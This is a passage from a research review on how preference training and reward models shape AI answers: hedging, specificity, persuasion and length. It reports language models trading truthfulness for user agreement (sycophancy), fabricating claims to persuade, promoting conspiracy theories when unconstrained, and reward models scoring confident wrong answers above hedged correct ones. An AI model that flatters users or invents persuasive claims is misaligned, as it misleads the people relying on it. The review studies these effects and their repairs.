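Wrong answers can also be convincing for reasons mostly unrelated to assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues cite 2023 work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that optimizing models for human preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for agreement with the user. They also cite Si and colleagues, who found that people can rely too heavily on convincing but incorrect explanations. A rater who holds a false belief has reason to accept a well-written defence of it, both because it reads well and because it confirms what they already think.

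People don't always prefer the most flattering chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed opinions with chatbots that had different personas. They were most satisfied with the ordinary chatbot, which had neither an objective nor a sycophantic persona and scored an average of 4.41 out of 5. The objective persona averaged 3.76, which was lower than two sycophantic personas. Because the conversations were about opinions, the scores don't show how people would react to an objective answer that corrected a date.

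Style can outweigh errors even in technical work. Hosking and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, in which people compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, although 52% of its answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. More recently, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested chatbots that gave out misinformation. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for checking the answers helped people become more sceptical.

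A reply can be conversational without being assertive, as in "Hmm, I think it might have been in March!" The Penn State experiment therefore shows that a conversational manner can lead people to trust false claims, but it gives no reason to expect that they would trust a hedged answer less.

### When people make good use of hedges

Raters slightly disfavour hedged texts in training data, but they may still benefit from hedges when they have something at stake. Zhou and colleagues ran a game with 50 rounds of hard trivia questions. In each round, the player saw an AI agent's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. Players learned the result after each round. Each version of the game had 25 participants, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring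 fifth to exclude people who weren't trying.

In one version, the agent used strengtheners for all its correct answers and hedges for all its wrong ones. Players quickly learned the pattern. In the first 20 rounds, they relied on 94% of the strengthened answers and 7% of the hedged ones; in later rounds, they relied on 99% and about 1%. Overall, they made the right choice 97% of the time.

In a second version, the agent used strengtheners for five wrong answers early in the game. Players relied on such answers 73% of the time and made the right choice in only 76% of the early rounds. The agent's wording was accurate for the remaining 30 rounds, but players still chose correctly only 86% of the time. In a third version, the agent hedged five correct answers instead. Players did even worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. The early confident errors therefore hurt players' later choices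 more than the needless hedges did.

Raters who compare answers for training are rarely told whether an answer's confidence was justified. If nobody tells them that a date stated as certain was wrong and that the other answer was right to say "probably", they have no chance to learn how useful the hedge is.

A hedge also has to be in the right place. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI partner's contributions to a shared task. When the researchers hedged only the incorrect contributions, acceptance of those fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones fell only from 79% to 74%. The hedges doubled the gap between the two acceptance rates, from 20 points to 40.

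The researchers then placed the hedges where the model itself was uncertain, and the benefit largely disappeared. Of the 42 contributions the model marked as doubtful, 13 were correct. Acceptance of the marked errors fell by about 16 points and acceptance of correct contributions by about 18, although neither change was statistically significant. People appear to have become warier overall but no better at spotting mistakes. A rater who has seen many hedges like these could reasonably discount them.

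Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, came closest to changing only the tone of an answer. They asked a language model to rewrite the same answer with hedges, with phrases such as "Undoubtedly", or with neither, without changing its content or level of detail. They varied the amount of detail separately, since detail may persuade on its own. The 304 participants recorded how strongly they believed a claim before and after reading the answer.

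Detailed answers with neither hedges nor emphatic phrases changed beliefs the most. Emphatic answers strengthened or weakened people's beliefs but were less effective at making them change sides. This agrees with the preference data, where plain text did slightly better than text with a strengthener. However, an answer could persuade a participant without earning a higher rating from them.

In 19.3% of all cases in this experiment, participants' beliefs moved away from the position the AI had taken, often because they had misread it. This was more likely after a hedged answer. In the fact-checking half of the experiment, the AI was always correct, so these participants moved away from the truth. A hedged answer such as "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro" can lead a reader to doubt the answer even when it is correct.

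Other experiments have shown benefits from expressing moderate, well-placed doubt. Xu and colleagues, as described by Wu and colleagues, found that appropriately expressed uncertainty produced more trust, more satisfaction and better task performance than either low or excessive confidence. Satisfaction is close to what a preference rating measures, so this is direct evidence against the idea that people always penalise hedging. Wu and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers.

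Researchers who develop better ways of hedging have also asked people which answers they prefer, but they usually compare one hedged style with another. In *MetaFaith* (2025), three graduate students in language processing judged 120 pairs of response sets by how well they conveyed the model's confidence. The researchers had prompted the model to express uncertainty in both sets. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) used a similar design to compare two trained methods of expressing uncertainty. Neither study compared hedged answers with unhedged ones, as raters would in preference training.

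In both designs, though, the judges saw three responses to the same question, which gave them evidence that ordinary raters lack. A judge who sees ChatGPT give three different birthdays for Mark Bils can tell that "probably" is justified. A rater comparing only "22 March 1958" with "probably 22 March 1958" can't tell this, and may reasonably assume that the first answer comes from a model with reliable information about the date.

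## Whether detail persuades, and whether it must be true

A rater who reads "22 March 1958" may take the exact date as a sign of knowledge of the subject. Experiments on hedging can't test this, because they change how sure an answer sounds but leave its claims the same. Psychologists have tested how detail itself affects jurors and judgements of probability. In more recent experiments on persuasion, researchers have counted the factual claims that language models make and checked whether they are true.

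### Trivial details and better stories

In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes a 1989 experiment with Elizabeth Loftus in which students acted as jurors. They read about a criminal case in which two eyewitnesses disagreed over whether the defendant was the culprit. Depending on the version, the defence witness said the culprit had dropped "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". The prosecution witness mentioned only "a few store items" and, in some versions, admitted that she couldn't remember what they were. When she admitted this, 47% of the students voted guilty if the defence witness was vague, but only 6% did if the defence witness named the items.

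The snacks had no bearing on who committed the crime. The students seem to have reasoned that a witness who remembered the snacks would also remember the culprit's face. Bell cites a 1981 experiment by Wells and Leippe that casts doubt on this reasoning. In it, people who identified the culprit correctly remembered peripheral details less well. A reader who trusts a whole biography because it opens with an exact birthday makes a similar inference.

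The effect depended on the other witness. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the extra detail made no statistically significant difference to the verdicts. Preference training can produce a similar comparison between "22 March 1958" and "He was born in 1958, but I don't know the exact date". If the result carries over, which it may not, the exact date should have a larger advantage over the answer that admits the gap than over a plain "1958". Bell also reports that four later studies with Jones (1994) found that minor details had no significant effect on how honest a person seemed.

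Adding detail to a claim can also make it seem more probable, even though the added detail makes it less probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of respondents chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

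Critics have objected that some people read the first option as "a bank teller who is not a feminist", or take "probable" to mean "plausible". But when Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement they would rather bet on, 56% still chose the more detailed one. How often people make the error does depend heavily on the wording. In a question about heart attacks, 65% of people made it when they estimated percentages, and only 25% when they estimated how many men out of 100.

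The added detail also has to fit the story. Feminism suits the description of Linda, but nothing known about Mark Bils makes 22 March a better fit than 19 May. The conjunction fallacy therefore gives little reason to expect raters to find an exact birthday more believable than a year. The fallacy is more relevant to invented causes. "The factory closed because energy prices had risen" is less likely to be true than "The factory closed", but the reason makes it a better story.

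### Claims and persuasion in political conversations

The largest body of evidence on factual claims comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, usually before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a position on one of 707 issues. The researchers gave it one of eight instructions on how to persuade, such as to tell stories, appeal to moral values or present facts and evidence.

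GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search scored the accuracy of each. On a sample of 198 messages, professional fact-checkers largely agreed with the claim counts (a correlation of 0.87) and the accuracy scores (0.84). The search model rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not.

The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best. It moved attitudes by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim per conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Adding one claim to an otherwise identical answer might have a different effect, because the instructions changed much more than the number of claims. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion is also uncertain, estimated at 0.76 with a 95%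 interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

Hackenburg and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. This resembles preference training because it rewards a reply for its effect on a reader without checking the facts. But it rewarded belief change rather than preference, and it only selected among the language model's replies without retraining the model.

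When two Llama models used this procedure, persuasion rose by 2.32 points and the models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so most of the gain probably came from something other than the number of claims, such as better-chosen arguments.

The table compares this result with three other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

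| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model selects replies (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to fabricate information (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

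The two GPT-4o versions are thought to be the same size and to differ mainly in how OpenAI trained them after pretraining. The newer one was more persuasive and much less accurate. That fits the hypothesis about preference training, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so preference training may not be the cause.

### Inaccuracy as a by-product

Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the explanation that a model making more claims simply gets more of them wrong, rather than that false claims help it persuade. Telling Llama to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive than telling it to present facts. Across their experimental conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

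The fabrication test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, or about one more false claim in every 40. Even if false claims were very persuasive, the effect of such a small increase would be hard to detect.

The by-product explanation is also compatible with the hypothesis about preference training. If making more claims earns a model more reward, and it soon runs out of claims it can make reliably, it will have to make ones it is less likely to get right, even if falsehood itself isn't rewarded. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. Participants in the conditions expected to be most persuasive therefore read roughly three times as many true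 claims as the overall average, but about seven times as many false ones.

### Whether readers notice

A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared language models with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The models were more persuasive than every group. The researchers then restricted the models to replies about as short and slow as the debaters'. This reduced the models' claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and their persuasive effect by 4.2 points, leaving them level with debaters who had received extra coaching.

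Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive impact (R² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Leaving out false claims therefore made the prediction worse, which would be surprising if they had no persuasive effect. The difference is only suggestive, though, because it is based on just 13 group averages, and persuaders who make more claims usually make more accurate ones too.

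Other results from these experiments suggest that content mattered more than style. When the researchers considered the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims was more strongly related to persuasion. The models also used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the models' advantage.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, or about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted models made about 12 and were no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open why claims matter. Each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely to include one that convinces a particular reader, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a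 strong case. Only the last explanation would mean that the appearance of evidence is persuasive in itself.

The participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up." Inaccurate claims were also linked as closely as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

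This is some evidence for the low detection rate that the birthday calculation depends on. It doesn't measure that rate directly, since a participant could spot a wrong figure and take it for an honest mistake. The participants were also in live conversations, often reading long replies, while a rater comparing two short answers may have time to look something up.

### When the truth favours one side

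A model can usually find facts to support either side of a political issue, so it has little need to invent them, but it is more likely to need invented ones to support a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model that was allowed to lie then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

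In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, although 26.5% of its claims for the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of its claims against them. Participants rated the arguments for the theories slightly stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84 for the arguments against them.

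Those ratings resemble a rater's judgement more than belief change does, and they favoured the less accurate side. However, the participants had chosen theories they found at least partly credible, so a model that argued for a theory was also agreeing with them to some extent. Sycophancy could therefore explain some of the difference.

The researchers next told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its false claims in favour of the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of the total, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Some of this drop occurred because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still only 64% of what it had been. Its arguments against the theories did not become detectably less persuasive.

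However, in a later experiment with newer models, those that made more false claims were not more persuasive. When the models argued for a theory with permission to invent evidence, 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok 4's and 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Claude raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok by 20.9 and Gemini by 16.1. These models differ in many ways, but the comparison provides no evidence that falsehood is persuasive in itself.

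These results are compatible with those of Hackenburg and colleagues if readers find false claims about as convincing as true ones. A model with plenty of true claims then gains nothing by replacing them with false ones, but a model that lacks true claims is less persuasive if it can't invent any. For example, a model that has learned only the year of someone's birth lacks a true claim about the exact date, so any exact date it gives is a guess.

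People did respond to accuracy once someone pointed out the errors, but raters rarely get such corrections. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started, after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

Facts can also persuade people of the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans who already believed a conspiracy theory. In the first, GPT-4 argued against the theory under different instructions:

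| Instruction to the model | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Persuade with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Persuade as briefly as possible | 13.8 |
| Persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

A model that gives detailed evidence can therefore leave people better informed, and a training method that discouraged all detail would sacrifice this benefit.

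The instruction to be brief also helps test whether the number of claims matters. It cut the model's claims by about a third, from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the model should have lost about 2.6 points of persuasion. Instead, it seemed to do slightly better, and a loss of 2.6 points lies outside the 95% interval for the difference. The 0.30 figure comes from British politics and may not apply to conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* suggests another possibility, that finding the right counterevidence matters more than supplying a lot of it.

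When instructed not to use facts or reasoning, the model made an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 under the other instructions. That instruction also removed sources and logical argument, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specificity. *Just the Facts* acknowledges this and recommends that future experiments vary specificity separately from the amount of evidence and its sources.

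### From changed minds to preferred answers

Persuasion experiments can't show directly what raters prefer, because an answer can change people's minds without earning a higher rating. Raters also often have no prior opinion to change. For example, someone who asks when Bils was born may have no date in mind.

The persuasion experiments also counted claims without measuring how specific each one was. "He was born in 1958" and "He was born on 22 March 1958" could each count as one claim. A model could therefore become much more specific without raising its claim count, or raise the count by adding vague claims.

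*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing specificity alone. The researchers asked GPT-4o to make an answer more general, then to rewrite that version to be more precise at about the same length. If the question were about the benefits of exercise, a specific answer might say that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while a vague one might say that it helps with weight and supports health. The test used 100 questions, most of them about research on language processing.

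The human judges chose the vague versions much less often than reward models did. Since vague answers typically touched on many topics and specific ones went deeper into a few, this suggests that people don't just reward the number of points an answer makes. But the judges were three of the researchers, who had defined vagueness as a flaw before they rated the answers. They also didn't check whether the added details were true. The result is some evidence that experts prefer specific answers, but it can't show whether they would prefer an unsupported detail to a less exact but true statement.

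People do not prefer an answer just because it looks more technical. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had crowdworkers compare plain answers with versions full of jargon, the crowdworkers chose the jargon versions only 20.9% of the time. Yet in a sample of the data used to train the reward models, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of comparisons in which only one answer had any. Jargon in ordinary data may often accompany real expertise, while a rewrite adds it without helping the reader. Exact dates could show the same pattern, with raters appearing to like them in existing data because better answers contain more of them.

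Invented references are a clearer case of detail without evidence, since they add only names and dates. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a study, separate from the PRISM analysis, in which Chen and colleagues (2024) found that fake references sway both human judges and language models acting as judges. This finding is closer to the hypothesis than a preference for true details is, although references also carry the authority of a source, which a detail such as a birthday does not.

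Research on automated judges has isolated the effect of detail more explicitly. *OffsetBias* (2024) defines "concreteness bias" as a judge's tendency to find an answer more credible because it contains figures, cited authorities or complex terms. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes this bias in a benchmark that controls for length. An equivalent test with people could start with the pairs of true dates suggested for the birthday calculation, then replace the exact date in each pair with a false one.

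Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, used false answers and told participants which ones were false. In one experiment, 71 people compared pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent for the model to know. One answer admitted that the model might not know, while the other gave false information. Participants chose the false answer 69.6% of the time. A table in the paper has the labels for this result reversed, but a second experiment with 80 people found nearly the same preference (68.3%).

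The birthday calculation assumed that raters would penalize any error they noticed. These participants knew about the error and still preferred the false answer to an admission of ignorance. If raters in preference training behaved the same way, better fact-checking alone would not lead them to prefer "I don't know." However, the false answers were also more confident and more informative, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants preferred the detail or just wanted an answer. It also didn't include a true but less specific answer, such as the year alone.

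The participants had little reason to care about accuracy, since they earned 50 cents whatever they chose. Another pair of experiments, by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, suggests that incentives matter. People saw a normal answer next to a copy with the true statements in bold and the false ones crossed out. When they only had to pick a favourite, 60% chose the unmarked answer. When they also had to judge whether a sentence from the answer was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong, the share fell to 51%.

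## What reward models learn about hedging, vagueness and length

In RLHF, raters' choices affect the language model only through the reward model, which can learn something different from what the raters meant. For example, the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested penalized hedges far more than the raters had. Other researchers have since tested newer reward models on complete answers, changing one feature at a time.

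### How a weak pattern becomes a strong one

A reward model can turn a mild preference among raters into a perfectly consistent one. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that in the data behind Skywork, a widely used family of open reward models, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.18. A reward model that learned exactly this gap would add 0.18 to every answer with jargon. It would therefore always score the one with jargon higher of two otherwise identical answers, although the raters were almost evenly split. With β at 0.1, training on that gap would multiply the odds of using jargon by nearly six.

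A reward model can also reward or penalize a feature only because it correlates with answer quality. If hedged answers in the data are wrong more often, and the reward model can't detect the errors directly, hedging becomes a useful predictor of error. The reward model will then give lower scores to correct answers that are hedged.

Ordinary preference data can't separate these effects, but a paired test can. The researcher takes an answer, changes a single feature and compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. If the feature has no systematic effect on the score, each version should win about half the time. Rewriting can introduce other differences, since a language model that adds jargon may also tidy the grammar. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, so that both versions they compared were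 rewrites. Researchers usually report how often one version wins, which measures how consistent a preference is but not how large.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how little data it takes to give a reward model a formatting preference. They removed every comparison containing a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. The model scored the version with a list higher in 51% of test pairs. They then added comparisons in which an answer with a list always beat the same answer without one. Additions amounting to 0.14% of the data raised the figure to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, additions of 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

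The added comparisons all agreed with one another, which is rare with real raters, but nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them. A reward model may learn about other uncommon features, such as hedges, from similarly few examples.

Existing reward models and judges also had strong preferences about format. Six of the seven that Zhang and colleagues tested chose the version with bold text at least 77% of the time. The models differed on links, which can look like evidence. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with a link 87% of the time, while the reward model ArmoRM did so 27% of the time.

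### Scores for stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a paired test on stated confidence using almost 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models that labels one answer in each pair as better. They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10 and ended each answer with a random rating, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

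The table includes a Llama 3 reward model, before and after a repair, and Tülu 2 DPO, a language model whose probabilities imply a reward.

| How often the model preferred... | ArmoRM | Tülu 2 DPO | Llama 3 reward model | Llama 3 after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the better answer, with no ratings | 92% | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| high confidence, on the same better answer | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
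| high confidence, on the same worse answer | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |
| a worse answer with high confidence to a better one with low | 59% | 36% | 52% | 31% |

A rating only a few characters long reduced ArmoRM's preference for the better answer from 92% to 41%. Both conventional reward models also gave higher scores to high confidence when it was attached to the worse answer. The DPO model had a much weaker tendency to do the same.

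RewardBench also covers conversation and safety, so a "worse" answer is not always a false one. Leng and colleagues point out that preference data rarely contains numerical confidence ratings, so the reward models probably didn't learn this preference from direct examples. They may have generalized from confident wording. Alternatively, "Confidence: 1" may look like an admission that the answer is poor, especially since the instruction asked for confidence that the answer was "accurate or helpful".

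### Two repairs: PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng and colleagues developed two repairs for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in the last stage of RLHF. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each chosen answer *y<sub>c</sub>* and rejected answer *y<sub>r</sub>* appears once with a high rating *h* and once with a low rating *l*, and training minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c,h) - r(x,y_c,l)\big) + \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_r,l) - r(x,y_r,h)\big)\Big]$$

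Here σ turns a score gap into a Bradley-Terry probability. The first term trains the reward model to score a chosen answer higher when it is paired with high confidence, and the second trains it to score a rejected answer higher when it is paired with low confidence.

The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence rating from the answer, obtains a score *r̂* for what remains, and compares this with a running average of recent scores, Δ*r*. The final reward is

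$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \Delta r)(s - 0.5)$$

where *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and *w* is set to 2. Suppose the running average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 20%. Confidence therefore pays only when the answer scores above average.

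The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, which reasoned step by step before answering. The averages cover all six tests that Leng and colleagues used.

| Test | PPO: ECE, accuracy | PPO-M: ECE, accuracy | PPO-C: ECE, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.257, 73.9% | 0.191, 77.0% | 0.155, 76.4% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.473, 41.1% | 0.428, 43.7% | 0.329, 46.8% |
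| Professional knowledge | 0.431, 46.4% | 0.433, 44.2% | 0.380, 43.5% |
| Average of six tests | 0.298, 64.4% | 0.256, 66.1% | 0.208, 65.8% |

On GSM8K, PPO-M reduced ECE by 6.6 points and raised accuracy by 3.1 points. Leng and colleagues' headline figures of 6.44 and 2.73 compare PPO-M with a version of PPO that used the same confidence prompts. On average, both repairs reduced ECE without sacrificing accuracy, although PPO-M did not help on professional knowledge.

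The two repairs, PPO-M and PPO-C, did more to lower the model's confidence overall than to make it more informative. Leng and colleagues also measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3 in the same setting, the average was 0.58 with PPO, 0.57 with PPO-M and 0.58 with PPO-C. For Mistral 7B, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.60 with both repairs.

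PPO-C's formula may contribute to this problem. The reward is linear in the stated confidence, *s*, so full confidence maximizes it when the expected score is above average, and zero confidence maximizes it when the expected score is below average. The formula therefore gives a model no incentive to state 70% confidence when 70% is right.

Neither repair checks facts. PPO-M trains the reward model to favor high confidence in whichever answer won the original comparison, and PPO-C relies on the reward model's score. If raters chose the false date "22 March 1958" over "1958", PPO-M would train the reward model to favor stating that date with high confidence.

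Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M objective to DPO, which reduced a Mistral model's ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.325 to 0.176. Much of that reduction came from the extra training data, since ordinary DPO on the same comparisons reduced ECE to 0.217.

### Scores for hedged answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested verbal hedges by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and "The answer is" before others, then scoring them with five reward models. Four were recent and close to the best available. The fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on the DeBERTa model. The questions came from four tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

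Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a plain wrong answer. Overall, all five reward models scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. The only exception among the twenty combinations of model and test was the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers. It scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

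Hedging also caused some correct answers to score lower than wrong ones. When only the correct answer had a hedge, accuracy (how often the correct answer scores higher than a wrong one) fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The first column below uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the other two average all four tests.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Loss after repair |
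|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 2.4% | 27.1 points | 0.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 6.1% | 23.1 points | 1.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 2.9% | 30.6 points | −1.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 28.3% | 22.6 points | 0.5 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 37.6% | 9.4 points | −3.6 |

These models might therefore score the wrong answer "The answer is 22 March 1958" above the correct answer "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 1 December 1958", even if they would score the correct date higher when neither answer was hedged. The test concerns only wording, since the hedged and unhedged versions of an answer give the same amount of detail.

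The penalty for hedging was sometimes smaller when the reward model was wrong about the answer. On PlausibleQA, the Allen Institute's model scored the unhedged version of a correct answer above the hedged one 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but only 23.5% of the time when it hadn't. On school mathematics, it scored the unhedged version higher more than 99% of the time in both cases. A reward model's scores can apparently reflect its own accuracy to some extent, but not reliably.

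### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues' repair requires no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes the score from them. The researchers averaged the activations *h* for hedged answers and for plain versions of the same answers, then subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction *p* that represents hedging. The repair removes the part of each answer's activations that lies along this direction:

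$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

When α is 1, the repair completely removes the part of the activations *h* that lies along the hedging direction *p*. In a typical reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights *v*, so the repair changes the score by −α(*p*<sup>⊤</sup>*h*)(*v*<sup>⊤</sup>*p*). The change is large only if the answer's activations lie far along the hedging direction and the reward model gives that direction a large weight.

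The average accuracy loss for hedged correct answers fell from 22.6 points to about zero. The reward models still tended to prefer the plain version of a correct answer when they could rank the plain answers correctly, but they usually preferred the hedged version when they couldn't. The four newer models' overall accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, changed by no more than 0.6 points.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues applied the same method to the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high", and measured the correlation between the label each reward model preferred and whether the model had chosen the right answer. Full removal raised the correlation for Skywork's Qwen 8B model from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered it for the Llama 8B model from 0.35 to 0.13. Removal at half strength left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

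Hedging remains a target for newer methods. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists it among the biases to correct in reward models, along with length and formatting.

### When reward models penalize length

Several newer reward models favour shorter answers when correctness is held fixed, contrary to the old complaint that reward models favour long ones. Fein and colleagues compared wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones. The correct solutions were either concise (171 words on average) or padded to 477 words. The older DeBERTa model chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was padded. All four newer models did worse with the padded version. The Allen Institute's model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, and Skywork's Llama 8B model from 75.2% to 67.7%.

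Fein and colleagues connect this to developers' efforts to remove the old bias from the training data. But on RewardBench 2, the newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, perhaps because longer answers are often better in ordinary data.

Penalizing length can make a model more confident as a side effect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model using the Skywork Llama 8B reward model and subtracted points for each token (a word or piece of a word). As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest level, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. They argue that such penalties discourage hedging because hedges add length. None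 of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting biases in preference training had measured whether the correction changed the trained model's confidence.

Without the length penalty, training left stated confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level. The same reward model had strongly penalized hedges in Fein and colleagues' test, so this result is evidence against a simple link between what a reward model penalizes and how the trained model behaves. However, stated confidence was a numerical rating, so the model may have dropped hedges such as "I think" without changing its ratings.

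### Why reward models may favour vague answers

Reward models clearly favour unhedged answers, but the most direct test of vagueness suggests that they favour vague answers over specific ones. This weakens the case that preference training rewards confident detail that the evidence does not support.

To compare vague and specific answers, Bharadwaj and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make the vague ones sound comprehensive and to explain the most relevant aspect in more depth in the specific ones. In one example, the question was how researchers had studied the generation of clarification questions. The specific answer discussed how researchers adapt language models such as BERT to the task, while the vague one went through eight broad topics, including "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges".

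Four reward models trained on Skywork data chose the vague version of an answer about 61% of the time on average. Their choices conflicted with the human majority on more than half of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as judges, also favoured vague answers more than people did.

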